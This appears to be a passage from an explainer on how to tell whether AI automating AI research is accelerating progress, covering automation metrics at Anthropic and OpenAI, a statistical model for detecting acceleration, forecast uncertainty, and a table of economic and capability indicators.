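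The share of code that Claude writes is a poor sign of acceleration, because writing code is only part of research and the share can't exceed 100 per cent. Once it reaches 90 per cent, it can't rise much further, however much more useful Claude becomes.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, which estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The rise is large, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Adoption of any new tool also tends to speed up at first and then slow as fewer people are left to adopt it, so seven months of data are not enough to distinguish ordinary adoption from a self-reinforcing loop.

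OpenAI measures how long its coding agents run. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of the company's human researchers. This ratio doesn't show that AI produced three-quarters of the research, because an agent might spend a day on something a person could do in an hour, or on something nobody needed. OpenAI also acknowledges that extra computing power caused some of the increase in research activity, and that people still steer the work.

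All these figures show growing automation, but none measures how much faster AI improves as a result. As a rough check, the best score on the Epoch index has risen at about the same rate since late 2024, although AI now does far more of the research. AI's contribution may still be too small to matter, or it may be making up for ideas getting harder to find. There may also be a delay, because models released in September 2026 depend largely on research from earlier in the year, when Claude led much less of it.

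AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) suggests that a better test is whether research output starts to grow with spending on computing instead of with the number of researchers. An AI company could check this by comparing the output of similar-sized teams that have different amounts of computing for AI agents. Outside the AI industry, more patents per researcher or faster drug approvals would be evidence of the same change. Neither had clearly improved by May 2026, but both would take years to do so.

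### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Even with perfect data, recognising acceleration would take time. Li and colleagues calculate how long, using a test that makes recognition as easy as possible.

In their model, AI software improves in separate steps that arrive at random times. The average wait between improvements stays the same if growth is steady, and shrinks by a fixed percentage with each improvement if growth is accelerating. An observer sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate of progress and how strong any acceleration would be. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer has to decide whether growth is steady or accelerating. The aim is to find how many improvements the observer must see to keep the chance of error at 5 per cent in either case.

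Suppose each improvement makes the software 10 per cent better. With Chan and colleagues' net exponent of 0.39, each improvement multiplies the speed of progress by 1.1^0.39, or about 1.04. An observer can't learn much from the first few waits between improvements, because chance affects them far more than a 4 per cent change does. But after 20 improvements, progress is about twice as fast, which is much easier to notice.

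For small improvements, the number required is approximately

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ is how much each improvement raises the logarithm of the speed, and 3.19 corresponds to an error rate of 5 per cent. In the example, ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1.1) = 0.037, so the formula gives about 29 improvements, compared with 30 from an exact calculation.

By the kth improvement, the speed has drifted from its starting value by about k × ℓ on the logarithmic scale, and the evidence from that wait is proportional to the square of the drift. The total evidence over n waits is proportional to ℓ²n³, so the n required for detection grows with the cube root of 1/ℓ². This is why it is called the cube-root law. If the acceleration per improvement is eight times weaker, the observer needs only four times as many improvements to detect it.

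The next table uses the same exponent and an initial growth rate of 15.4 per cent a month.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Speed of progress by then | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times the initial speed | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
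| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | About 8 days |

An observer can recognise acceleration with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small improvements, but with almost none left if it consists of a few breakthroughs. This makes frequent, detailed measurements valuable, since a record of major model releases alone could omit most of the smaller improvements.

Real observers would do worse. They don't know exactly how fast AI was improving initially, and Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that this uncertainty would raise the number of improvements needed by about 59 per cent. If each improvement were 10 per cent, observers would then need about 48 and have less than three months left. The test also assumes that any acceleration starts at a known time, and it allows only one decision. Someone who repeated it after each improvement would raise more false alarms.

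It is also not obvious what to count as an improvement. Li and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. The manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results, and OpenAI withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Counting manuscripts would give a very different total from counting independent, correct results.

METR's measurements show how little data there is. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Reaching 16 hours from there takes about eight doublings. Under the ideal conditions of the test, an observer would need nine improvements of that size. The comparison is loose because time horizon isn't the same as software quality, but eight noisy doublings are probably too few to show whether progress is still accelerating.

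### Forecasts that stay uncertain

Recognising an explosion wouldn't settle its date, since the uncertainty in Li and colleagues' model shrinks only in proportion to the time left.

If each improvement doubles software quality and the exponent is 0.39, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current average wait for a doubling. In 90 per cent of cases, the time left is between 2.1 and 7.1 times that wait. This range is about 10 to 32 months if the average wait is 4.5 months, and about 2 to 7 months if it is one month. Smaller improvements would narrow both ranges.

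This is a problem for any response that takes a fixed amount of time, such as passing a law. Li and colleagues calculate that a 12-month response has a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time only if it begins while the average doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already below that threshold. If this model were right, people would therefore have to begin such a response before AI took over all AI research.

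The result applies only to this model and assumes that its constants are known. In practice, people would learn more about the exponent as they gathered data, which could make their forecasts more precise. They could also respond to the current doubling time instead of waiting for a confident forecast of the date.

### The signs so far

The table applies the two readings to the AI sector as well as to the whole economy, and the answers could differ between rows.

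| Sign | Smooth reading predicts | Stepwise reading predicts | Latest value | Evidence against smooth | Evidence against stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth | A gradual rise over decades | About 3%, then a rapid rise to a new constant rate | 3.1% forecast for 2026 | Output doubles in one year without first doubling in four | Growth keeps rising for decades without levelling off |
| AI's share of American output | A rise, with growth elsewhere also picking up | A rapid rise, with little change elsewhere | 0.8% in 2025, up from about 0.15% in 2023 | AI accounts for nearly all the extra growth | The share levels off at a few per cent |
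| Yearly growth of AI output, in money | An increase as the sector gets larger | A high, fairly constant rate | 2.4-fold for AI GDP, more than 5-fold for two companies' revenue | Growth slows as the sector gets larger | Growth falls to ordinary rates while AI is still small |
| AI capability | Each doubling takes less time than the last | One speed-up, then a steady pace | About 14 Epoch points a year since late 2024 | The pace stays the same as AI does more of the research | The pace keeps rising over many doublings |
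| AI's part in AI research | Progress keeps accelerating after full automation | Progress settles at a faster pace after full automation | Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development | Full automation brings no lasting acceleration | Acceleration continues long after full automation |
| American productivity, especially in industries that use AI | A gradual rise over many years | Little change until AI can do most tasks | Up 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 | A sudden jump after years of ordinary growth | A broad, gradual rise long before AI can do most tasks |
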